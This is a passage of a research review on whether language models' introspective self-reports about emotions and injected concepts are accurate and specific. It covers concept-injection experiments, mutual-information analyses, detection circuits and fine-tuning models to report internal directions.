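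In 99% of its responses, Mythos 5 stated that it could not verify whether its introspection has access to its underlying computations. Claude Opus 5, released in July, described its reports as unreliable 97% of the time, and 74% of the time it added that it might be answering positively only because of its training (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). These statements are also self-reports, and training may have shaped them as much as it shaped the ratings. Anthropic notes that concern about trained-in reports appeared in about 20% of summarised opinions from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and about 80% from Mythos 5, and suggests the increase may be due to more discussion of the risk in training data.

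Later system cards summarise the models' views on the same scale from negative to positive. Anthropic described Opus 5's view of its circumstances as mildly positive, and reported in September that Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment was in line with that of other recent models. The latest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

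### Applying the human index of emotion differentiation

Neither version of the conversation study computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) that psychologists use to measure emotion differentiation, and the June system card could not have done so with a single rating. The published correlations do allow a rough estimate. The ratings of happiness, interest and focus, the three positive states, had an average correlation of 0.40. If their variances were equal, the ICC for the three ratings would be

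3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67

The same calculation gives 0.35 for the probe scores before the question and 0.47 for those after it. By this index, the models' ratings distinguish the three states less well than their activations do. Part of the 0.67 reflects a real correlation between happiness and interest.

A comparison with people is much less certain. Schmitt and colleagues' average score for 15 negative emotions corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28, lower than the models' 0.40. But their participants rated different emotions over two weeks of their own lives, while the models rated three states in short conversations that researchers arranged. A closer comparison would have models rate several emotions of the same valence, such as anger, fear and sadness, in situations that people have also rated.

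The ICC would also fail to detect the problem in the larger models, because it measures whether ratings vary separately, not whether each one follows the right state. In LLaMA 8B, the impulsivity rating had a correlation of −0.46 with the focus rating, which would count as good differentiation on this index, but an association of only 0.03 with its own probe.

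## Asking models to name a concept planted in their activations

Researchers can create the state themselves instead of relying on a probe. In concept injection, they steer a model with the direction of a known concept, such as bread, then ask whether it notices anything and what it is. Specific reports would name whichever concept was injected. The best Claude models in the first such experiment did this in about a fifth of trials. Researchers have found that in other models, noticing an injection and naming the concept often don't occur together.

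### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. He computed a direction for each of 50 randomly chosen words by recording the activations just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. In each trial, the model first read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so half the time. The researcher then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the word's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer, from just before this question until the end of the answer.

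Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept, and the model might then base its claim on its own odd choice of words. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, one answer began by denying any injected thought, brought up amphitheaters for no apparent reason, and only then claimed to detect something.

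Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A model guessing among all possible words would almost never be right, so 20% is good evidence that the injected concept affected the answer. When it failed, the model usually denied noticing anything, although its wording sometimes showed the concept's influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, it became absorbed in the concept or wrote nonsense.

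### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. First, it must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training gives an accurate but ungrounded report. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Gemini's answer about its temperature meets Comșa and Shanahan's criterion but fails Lindsey's third, since Gemini could infer the answer from its own sentence.

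The last criterion is a metacognitive representation, which means the model must register that it has the state and not merely express it. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then its answer "I am thinking about love" may reflect only that tendency. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected anything at all, because a tendency to say "love" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

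None of the four criteria amounts to specificity. Grounding requires a report to change when the state it describes changes, but does not require it to stay the same when other states change.

Several controls address simpler explanations. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they did not create a general bias towards agreement. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it mention the concept. To test this, Lindsey invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

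The wording of the question mattered more. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

Lindsey also injected directions with no known meaning. Random directions had to be much larger than concept directions before the model noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only nine in 100. Reversed concept directions worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. The model may have correctly detected these injections but made up the concepts it named.

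### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

The 20% figure counts only trials in which the model both detected and named the concept, so it can't show how the two abilities are related. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, graded them separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers but named the concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection.

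The models often repeated the same wrong guesses. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple" and another 6% were "dog". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess a typical word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of people who sincerely give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

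The wrong guesses look uniform partly because of the grading. The instructions told the grader to accept any answer related in meaning to the injected concept, such as "cold" for snow. The list of concepts included grief, misery and sadness, so a model that named sadness after an injection of grief would probably have been marked correct. Entanglement predicts such errors, but this grading counts them as correct answers. The preference for "apple" is still good evidence of default guessing, but the absence of related concepts among the errors is not evidence against entanglement.

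Three further experiments also separated detecting from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's name into the conversation by replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with a word such as "Bread". This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer they tested. Qwen's naming rate rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The models still claimed no detections without an injection, so the visible word helped them guess the content but did not trigger the claim on its own.

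In the second test, they stopped steering Qwen just before it answered. It detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the concept less often if the injection was in layer 50 or later. Mentions did not fall significantly for layers 20 to 40, so some information about the concept must have remained after early injections. This fits a content-free mechanism less well, although Qwen seldom named the concept at those layers in either condition.

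The third experiment measured how many words into its answer Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the concept was injected at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was injected at layer 35, as if continued steering gradually overcame the default guess.

Detection itself may be less specific than Lindsey's controls suggest. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered models a transcript and asked whether a different model had received an injection, which the steered models could not know. For many injection layers, they said yes about as often as when asked about themselves. The researchers then chose an injection layer and strength where this bias was small. Even with these settings, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, after a researcher said this might happen. It claimed to detect an injected thought more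 often, so part of the effect seems specific to that question, but a yes alone is weak evidence about the model's state.

### Judging the strength of an injection

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) conclude from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that models may be able to detect how strong an injection is even when they cannot identify its content. With Lindsey's prompt, the model named the concept in 20% of trials at the best combination of layer, strength and type of vector, but in only 3.3% across all conditions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was close to chance, at best 56% with two options and 18% with ten. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

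When asked to classify the strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, the model was right 18.3% of the time over all conditions, compared with 25% for guessing, though incoherent answers also counted as failures. Its highest accuracy, 70%, came from trials that all used a strength of 9. The right answer in all of them was "moderate", so a model that simply preferred that word could have done as well. To show that the model perceives strength, researchers would need to check whether its answer changes when only the strength changes.

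### Mutual information between planted and named concepts

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well reports distinguish concepts, because a model can be wrong in a consistent and informative way. Mutual information measures how much the named concept reveals about the planted one. Let X be the planted concept and Y the named one. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is high when the model gives many different answers. H(Y|X) is the average entropy left once the planted concept is known. The result is in bits.

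Suppose researchers plant anger in half the trials and fear in the other half. A model that always names the right emotion gives 1 bit of information per answer about which one was planted. A model that always answers "fear" is right half the time but gives 0 bits. A model that is right 75% of the time for each emotion gives only 0.19 bits. A model that always swaps the two names is never right, but it also gives 1 bit because its answers still distinguish the two states.

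Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with nine concepts, so perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was always the same. They then stopped steering and asked which concept, if any, they had injected. The model had to answer with a number from a list of options that they reshuffled between trials, so a lingering tendency to produce the word "bread" would not have been enough to choose the right number.

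Across 24 versions of the prompt, the mutual information ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. The upper figure is slightly more than is needed to sort the concepts perfectly into three equally likely groups. The researchers read the digits at layer 62 of 64 with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The information dropped sharply in the final two layers, and the researchers removed the option "no injection" before the calculation. The results therefore show what the model could distinguish shortly before answering, which may be more than it would report.

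### Whether errors fall on related concepts

If entanglement limits these reports, a model should confuse concepts with similar directions, such as fear and death, more than unrelated ones. The table shows results for a prompt that correctly described the injection and explained how a model might detect it. The mutual information for this prompt was 1.05 bits. The second column gives the probability that the model named each concept when the researchers planted it. The third gives the average probability that the model named that concept across all nine planted concepts.

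| Planted concept | Probability of the right answer | Average probability of this answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

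The model gives the right answer an average probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. About three-quarters of the probability on wrong answers goes to "programming" and "truth", which are the usual answers even when the planted concept is cats or bread, so most errors don't reflect similarity in meaning to the planted concept. Like "apple", these words seem to be defaults, and "programming" is an unsurprising one for a model built to write code.

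One error does fit entanglement. After an injection of fear, the model gave "death" a higher probability than "fear", and a higher probability than it gave "death" after an injection of death. This resembles how LLaMA 3B's focus rating followed the happiness probe more closely than the focus probe. But "death" was also the third most common answer overall, and love was most often confused with truth, which is not obviously related to it. The test is weak because it uses nine hand-picked and mostly unrelated concepts. A better test would plant several related concepts and check whether pairs with higher cosine similarity are confused more often.

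The mutual information is still evidence against the strongest version of Lederman and Mahowald's claim, since a signal with no content could not help a model choose among nine concepts. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the activations may retain traces of steering that the model does not recognise as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and claim only that later processing uses the injected representation to answer, not that the model represents the fact that it has such a state.

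The two studies also contradict each other less than they seem to. Lederman and Mahowald let the model name any word, so a strong default such as "apple" could override weak information about the concept. Choosing from a list rules out most defaults and makes weak information easier to use, just as people can often recognise a name they cannot recall.

Whether the model detects an injection also depends on more than its ability to identify one. In Qwen 32B, prompts that made detection more sensitive also tended to give higher mutual information (correlation 0.68). In the two larger models that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

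### Circuits for detecting and naming

The internal mechanisms may explain why a model might detect an injection without identifying it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B using transcoders, networks trained to approximate parts of the model with interpretable features. By default, "gate" features in later layers push the model to say it detects nothing. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say it detects an injection.

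Some evidence carriers respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that responds to granite. Others respond to surprised interjections and similar phrases. Hundreds of thousands of these carriers, each with a small effect, act on a common set of gates. A gate can therefore open for either granite or bread without transmitting which one opened it. This mechanism could make reports less specific even if the concepts' directions were perpendicular.

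Naming an injected concept depends largely on different components from detecting one. Macar and colleagues measured naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and letting the model complete the sentence. Switching off the leading gate features lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1% of trials, but correct completions only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while correct completions became more common as injections moved towards the end of the network. Correct completions are weaker evidence of introspection than detection, because a model steered towards bread in a late layer is likely to write "bread" even without introspecting.

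In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected steering both from the first concept to the second and from the second to the first. These directions are exact opposites, so detection also did not depend on a single direction that makes a "yes" answer more likely. The mechanism therefore responds partly to the size of a disturbance, regardless of its direction.

Macar and colleagues also removed the direction that leads the model to refuse requests, since training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the model falsely reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. The rate at which it both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The model reported injections much more often after the change, but it was no better at identifying them. It named the right concept in about 43% of its detections before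 the change and 38% after.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division in three smaller models, using a different task. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The text was always identical, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so no grader had to interpret it. For concepts that had worked well in earlier tests, the models on average chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

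Zou and colleagues looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that influenced which position it reported. To make the two groups conflict, they copied in the gate heads' outputs from one trial and the router heads' outputs from another trial with a different injected position. The models named the position from the router heads' trial 38% to 40% of the time, and the position from the gate heads' trial 3% to 5% of the time.

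Both studies distinguish whether a model reports a change from what it says about the change. But the router heads select where an injection occurred, not which concept was injected, so this circuit can't explain how a model tells bread from dust. It does show that reports can be specific about one property of a state, such as an injection's location, when nobody has tested whether they are specific about another.

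Differences in how the model reads an injection also mattered more than differences in its size. An attention head finds relevant information by comparing a query with the keys of earlier tokens. Concepts that the models located accurately changed the keys 8% to 22% more than other concepts, but the gate heads' queries responded to those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. Two equally strong states may therefore differ considerably in how easily a model can report them.

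### Confusing injections with unusual text

A model that detects anomalies might react the same way to an injection and to strange text. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this and found that models that detected injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies of any kind. They argue that introspection requires both privileged access to a state and a second process that monitors that state.

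The models' reports are not specific about the source of a change, but this does not necessarily mean that the models lack access to their states. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out, changing the input also changes the activations, so a model could detect both kinds of change internally and still not know where they came from.

Other tasks suggest that models can sometimes separate an injected concept from the text they are reading. Lindsey injected an unrelated word while Claude models read a sentence, then asked them either to repeat the sentence or to name the word they were thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Zou and colleagues' task, placing the concept's name in the text without an injection did not lead the models to report its position accurately. Neither result directly answers the challenge, because neither task asked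 a model to decide whether an anomaly came from the text or from an injection.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Detection signals often seem to disappear before a model answers. When Qwen and Llama denied noticing an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" probabilities in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. The ratio fell again in the late layers. Injections tended to lower it on unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they did not simply push the models towards "yes".

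Prompts can bring out some of this signal. With no background information, the probability that Qwen 32B would answer yes was 0.3%, and an injection barely changed it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and about 0.8% without one. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B worse at detecting injections, mainly because the model claimed to detect one in 97% of the trials that had none. An explanation can therefore make a model more likely to report an injection without making its reports more informative.

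The gap extends beyond words such as "bread". In Ferrara's pain study (November 2026), the state changed behaviour and stayed decodable from the activations, but reports of it hardly exceeded those in matched controls. If a state can affect behaviour without affecting reports, a model's failure to report it is weak evidence that it is absent. A successful probe or logit-lens reading also does not show that the model could have reported the state.

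### Planted and natural states

Planted concepts differ from a model's ordinary states in ways that could make them easier or harder to report. They are often stronger, for example. Lederman and Mahowald multiplied the difference between a concept's activations and neutral ones by 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and by 7 to 10 for Llama. A state that arises in conversation may never be that far from normal.

An injected concept is also unrelated to the conversation, and the detection circuit may be responding to this mismatch. If a user describes a bereavement and the model's sadness score rises, the rise fits the context, so an anomaly detector could fail to activate even though the state is strong. Success with planted concepts would therefore not imply that the model can report sadness when sadness fits the context, which is when people would usually ask about it.

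The injected directions may represent topics more than states. Lindsey takes the sadness direction from the model's activations just before it explains what sadness is. A model injected with this direction could correctly report that it is "thinking about sadness" without being in the state that makes it write sad answers. Emotion probes have the same problem, but it is more serious here because naming a topic counts as success.

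Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested something closer to a natural state, using a version of Qwen that training had made broadly misaligned, or inclined to harmful behaviour in many situations. This version processed the first part of the conversation, and the ordinary model then took over to answer the question. The ordinary model's probability of reporting an injection rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average, while its answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by 11.9 points. They do not interpret this as detection. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that success with single words may not extend to broader states.

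Models do seem to use their earlier activations in a more ordinary task, judging whether they meant to say something. In another experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have a similar effect, so Claude's answer depended on its state before the word appeared.

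By contrast, steering LLaMA 3B before the question hardly changed its numeric ratings, except for focus. The models differ greatly in size, but the questions are also very different. Looking back at what it was about to say helps a model judge whether it intended a word, and training to resist words that users insert into its responses may have taught it to do this. Ordinary training gives it no comparable reason to check how interested it was a moment ago.

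Researchers could bring the two kinds of experiment closer together by planting anger, fear and sadness with directions built from emotional text, at strengths that occur in ordinary conversations. They could plant each emotion both in conversations where it fits and in conversations where it does not, then ask the model to choose from a list of emotions. If detection depends on a mismatch between the emotion and the conversation, the model's reports should be less accurate where the emotion fits. If overlap between directions causes the errors, the model should mistake fear for anxiety more often than for anger in both settings.

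## Training models to report on chosen internal directions

A language model that reports fear as anger may be unable to tell the two states apart, or its training may never have required it to. Further training can help distinguish these explanations. If the model can learn to report each of two overlapping states correctly, the overlap does not explain its errors before that training.

Researchers have trained models to report on internal directions that the researchers chose, either with examples in the prompt or by changing the models' weights. Some of the trained models name or locate injected concepts far more accurately than before, even concepts that were not in their training. But these experiments did not test pairs of overlapping states, so they only partly show how specific the models' self-reports are.

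### Labelled examples in the prompt

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted a technique from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B read short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gives a vector h̄. They then projected h̄ onto a direction w and converted the result into a label:

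label = 1 if w · h̄ is above the median for that direction, otherwise 0

The prompt contained up to 256 labeled sentences, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. It described the label as a score of the model's "brain" activation but did not explain what the direction meant, so the model had to infer this from the examples.

One direction came from a logistic regression that separated moral from immoral acts. The others were principal components of the activations, ranging from the first to the 512th. The model reported the moral direction best, and its accuracy rose quickly with more examples before levelling off. Among the principal components, it was more accurate on the earlier ones, which account for more variance. For every direction, it did much worse than a logistic regression with access to the activations. The activations therefore contained information about the labels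 that the model did not use.

Overlap between the principal components cannot explain why the later ones were hard to report, because the components are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated in the data used to compute them. A state can therefore be hard to report even if its direction is separate from the others. The results also cannot show how much overlap would affect reporting, since these components do not overlap.

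Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether the model could control its activations. They asked it to imitate one of the labels, either while writing its own sentence or while processing one they supplied. The model shifted its activations in the intended direction in both cases, but much less when it could not choose the words.

Ji-An and colleagues measured how precise this control was by dividing a prompt's effect on its target component by its average effect on all the components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th, so they estimate that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions of its 4,096-dimensional activation space. They infer that the space it can report on is also much smaller than the full space.

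The estimate is rough because they tested no component between the 32nd and the 128th, and because a ratio above 1 means only that the target moved more than average. Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other components did. Control of the early components was therefore not specific by Campbell and Fiske's standard, which compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its column.

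Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also conclude that models can report only a privileged set of their internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If the difference between two emotions lies outside that set, a model may fail to distinguish them in its reports even though a probe can do so easily.

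### Predicting the labels from the text

A model could predict these labels without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe kind acts, it can judge whether the new sentence does too. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting the logistic regression, so the resulting direction in activation space no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Second, they used simple probes to predict the principal-component labels from the average of a sentence's token embeddings, which represent each token without its context. The probes did as well as the model or better.

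The second test is the stronger objection because the first may have changed more than the direction's meaning. A direction fitted to shuffled labels may also account for little of the variance in the activations, and such directions are harder to report. The embedding probes show that the original task does not require access to internal states, but not that the model solved it without such access. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

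More obscure labels would not fully solve this problem. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently complex rule could always predict the labels from the text alone. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

### Changing the state without changing the text

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) included such an intervention in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They studied conflicts between what a model had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and what a prompt claimed, such as that the capital is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, divided the scores into three levels, and had the model predict the level from 30 labelled examples.

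Singh and colleagues found that probes could predict these levels from the embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the probes were right 50% of the time for the learned answer and 55% for the false one, while the model was right 46% and 54% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the probes were right 57% and 50% of the time, while the model was right 48% and 42% of the time. The probes may have relied on how common the names are.

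But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected an activation representing the false answer, without changing the text, and the model's reports shifted accordingly. If the reports had depended only on the visible words, they would not have changed. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could have computed its report from its representations of the names, which the injection had altered. If so, the report depended on an internal state, but not necessarily on the strength of the belief it described.

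*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a related problem, in which an intervention may change both a state and the report about it without the state causing the report. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, could make a model seek risks and also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model could then repeat this even in an unfamiliar situation where it behaves cautiously.

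An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, shows both the promise of trained reports and this difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as apartments or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave five attributes randomly chosen weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that their choices implied. After the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for choices that this training had not covered.

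This is good evidence that training can improve reports about several separate quantities, because the weights were random and could not be inferred from common sense about what people want. Models without the first round of fine-tuning could not guess them. But the fine-tuned models may have been recalling stored facts about their preferences. The preferences were also lasting traits, whereas an emotion rating is supposed to describe a passing state.

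*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses causal bypassing. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues found in that paper that models' accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on information correlated with the signal, and that training the models on interventions reduced this reliance.

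This is the most direct answer to the embedding probes, because it concerns what the reports depend on as well as how accurate they are. It is also relevant to blurring, because sadness often accompanies anger and gloomy words in ordinary text, so a model can learn to label sadness from any of them. If researchers change sadness alone and set the correct answer accordingly, the other cues no longer predict the label. However, the model may still rely partly on correlated information, and even if it stops using the text, it may confuse two similar internal signals.

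Examples in the prompt can also distort a model's reports about its state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad studied reports about emotion-like states in three open models while intervening on their activations. When the examples came from a different intervention, the reports moved towards answers that fitted those examples. Explicitly tying the report to the right intervention reduced this effect. A test should therefore also change the examples while keeping the state fixed, and check that the report stays the same.

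### Fine-tuning models to name injected concepts

Lindsey's original injection experiment did not train the models for the task. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to detect and name concepts injected only at the last token before its answer. The training used 40 concepts, such as "storm" and "lie", at four strengths. Half of the examples had no injection, and the model was trained to report that it detected nothing in those.

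The test used 20 new concepts. At the lowest strength, the model detected 19 of them and named 17 correctly (85%). At the highest strength, it detected 19 and named 11 correctly. Stronger injections often made it repeat itself or write nonsense. Before training, it had named the right concept in one of 240 trials across old and new concepts.

The trained model made no false detections in 60 trials without an injection, compared with four before training. Fonseca Rivera gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 6% for the false detection rate. But a trial without an injection is the same whichever concept it is listed under, so these trials could differ only in the wording of the question and random variation in the answer. This makes them weaker evidence than 60 different situations would be.

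Detection may have improved partly because the model learned to stop saying that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts, which was its usual answer before training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues substantially increased detection of injected concepts by adding one trained vector to a model's activations. The vector was the same in every trial, so it contained no information about whether a concept had been injected. It must have made existing information easier to report. Unlearning the denial cannot fully explain Fonseca Rivera's results, though, because the model also had to produce the right word for 17 new concepts.

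Lindsey requires a model to claim a detection before it mentions the concept. Training also makes this requirement a weaker test. Fonseca Rivera's model learned a fixed sentence that begins with "I detect an injected thought about", so the claim of detection comes first whatever process produces the answer. The injected direction may simply make the concept's name more likely at the end of that sentence.

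Fonseca Rivera did not systematically test confusion between similar concepts, but some of the results are encouraging. The model named "tornado" correctly at all four strengths, although "storm" was one of its training concepts and would have been an easy mistake. It always distinguished "avalanche" from "glacier", and at the lowest strength it named both "telescope" and "microscope" correctly. Few of its reported errors look like confusion with a similar concept. It called "origami" a "lie" or "anime", and it called "galaxy" "IGN". "Lie" was a training concept and may have become a default answer, as "apple" was for Qwen.

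Fonseca Rivera and Africa later fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Singh and colleagues report that it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but they set such results aside because fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. This is a reasonable objection to using trained models as evidence about ordinary ones, but it matters less for whether overlap prevents specific reports, because any mechanism that separated two overlapping states would show that overlap does not prevent them.

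In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models, calls the results so far "fairly messy", and concludes that factors other than introspection can explain much of the apparent success. Models trained to report on chosen directions need the same scrutiny, because training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them.

### Fine-tuning models to locate an injection

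Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to report where an injection occurred. They showed the model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked for that sentence's number. They avoided yes-or-no questions because an injection made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" by the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about the Moon being made of green cheese.

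The table shows accuracy on 50 concepts that were not in the training data. Guessing would give 10%. The averages cover all the layers and strengths tested, and the other columns show accuracy for the best combination.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Best before | Best after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |

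The two larger models could already locate injections perfectly under some conditions, so training mainly let them succeed under more conditions. Only the smallest model gained an ability it had hardly shown before.

Hahami and colleagues also report that training carried over to a new task, in which the model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training only brought the model up to about chance on average, although its accuracy was perfect under the best conditions. Training may have removed a tendency to choose the weaker injection more than it taught a general ability to judge injection strength.

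The task has no false-alarm rate, because one of the sentences always contained an injection. In one version, the researchers also trained the models to name the concept, but they did not report how often the names were right. This added training lowered the smallest model's accuracy at locating injections from 60.6% to 55.5%. The results show that training can make reports of location more specific, but they do not show whether it does the same for reports of content.

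Location may also be unusually easy to report. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences contained an injection and compared its answers with those of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers published versions from every stage of its training. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%, without fine-tuning for this task. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

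These figures are for injection at the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues injected at a later layer, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the finished model only 37.7%. Most of the information was still available, but the model used much less of it. A similar gap for overlapping emotions would mean that the model had not learned to use a distinction that its activations contain.

### A test of trained specificity

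A direct test would be to train a model to report pairs of states with different amounts of overlap. For example, fear could be paired separately with anxiety, anger and boredom. The pairs would need similar shares of variance and equally clear meanings, because Ji-An and colleagues found that both affect how well a model reports a direction. Otherwise, a difference between high-cosine and low-cosine pairs might not be due to overlap.

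Researchers would then change one state and use probes corrected for overlap to check that the other had not changed, including at later layers. The training labels should also come from corrected probes, because labels based on plain projections would reward the model for failing to distinguish the two states.

The visible text, including the examples in the prompt, has to be identical in every condition. Some trials should change the first state, some the second, some both and some neither, so that a model cannot succeed by always giving the same answer.

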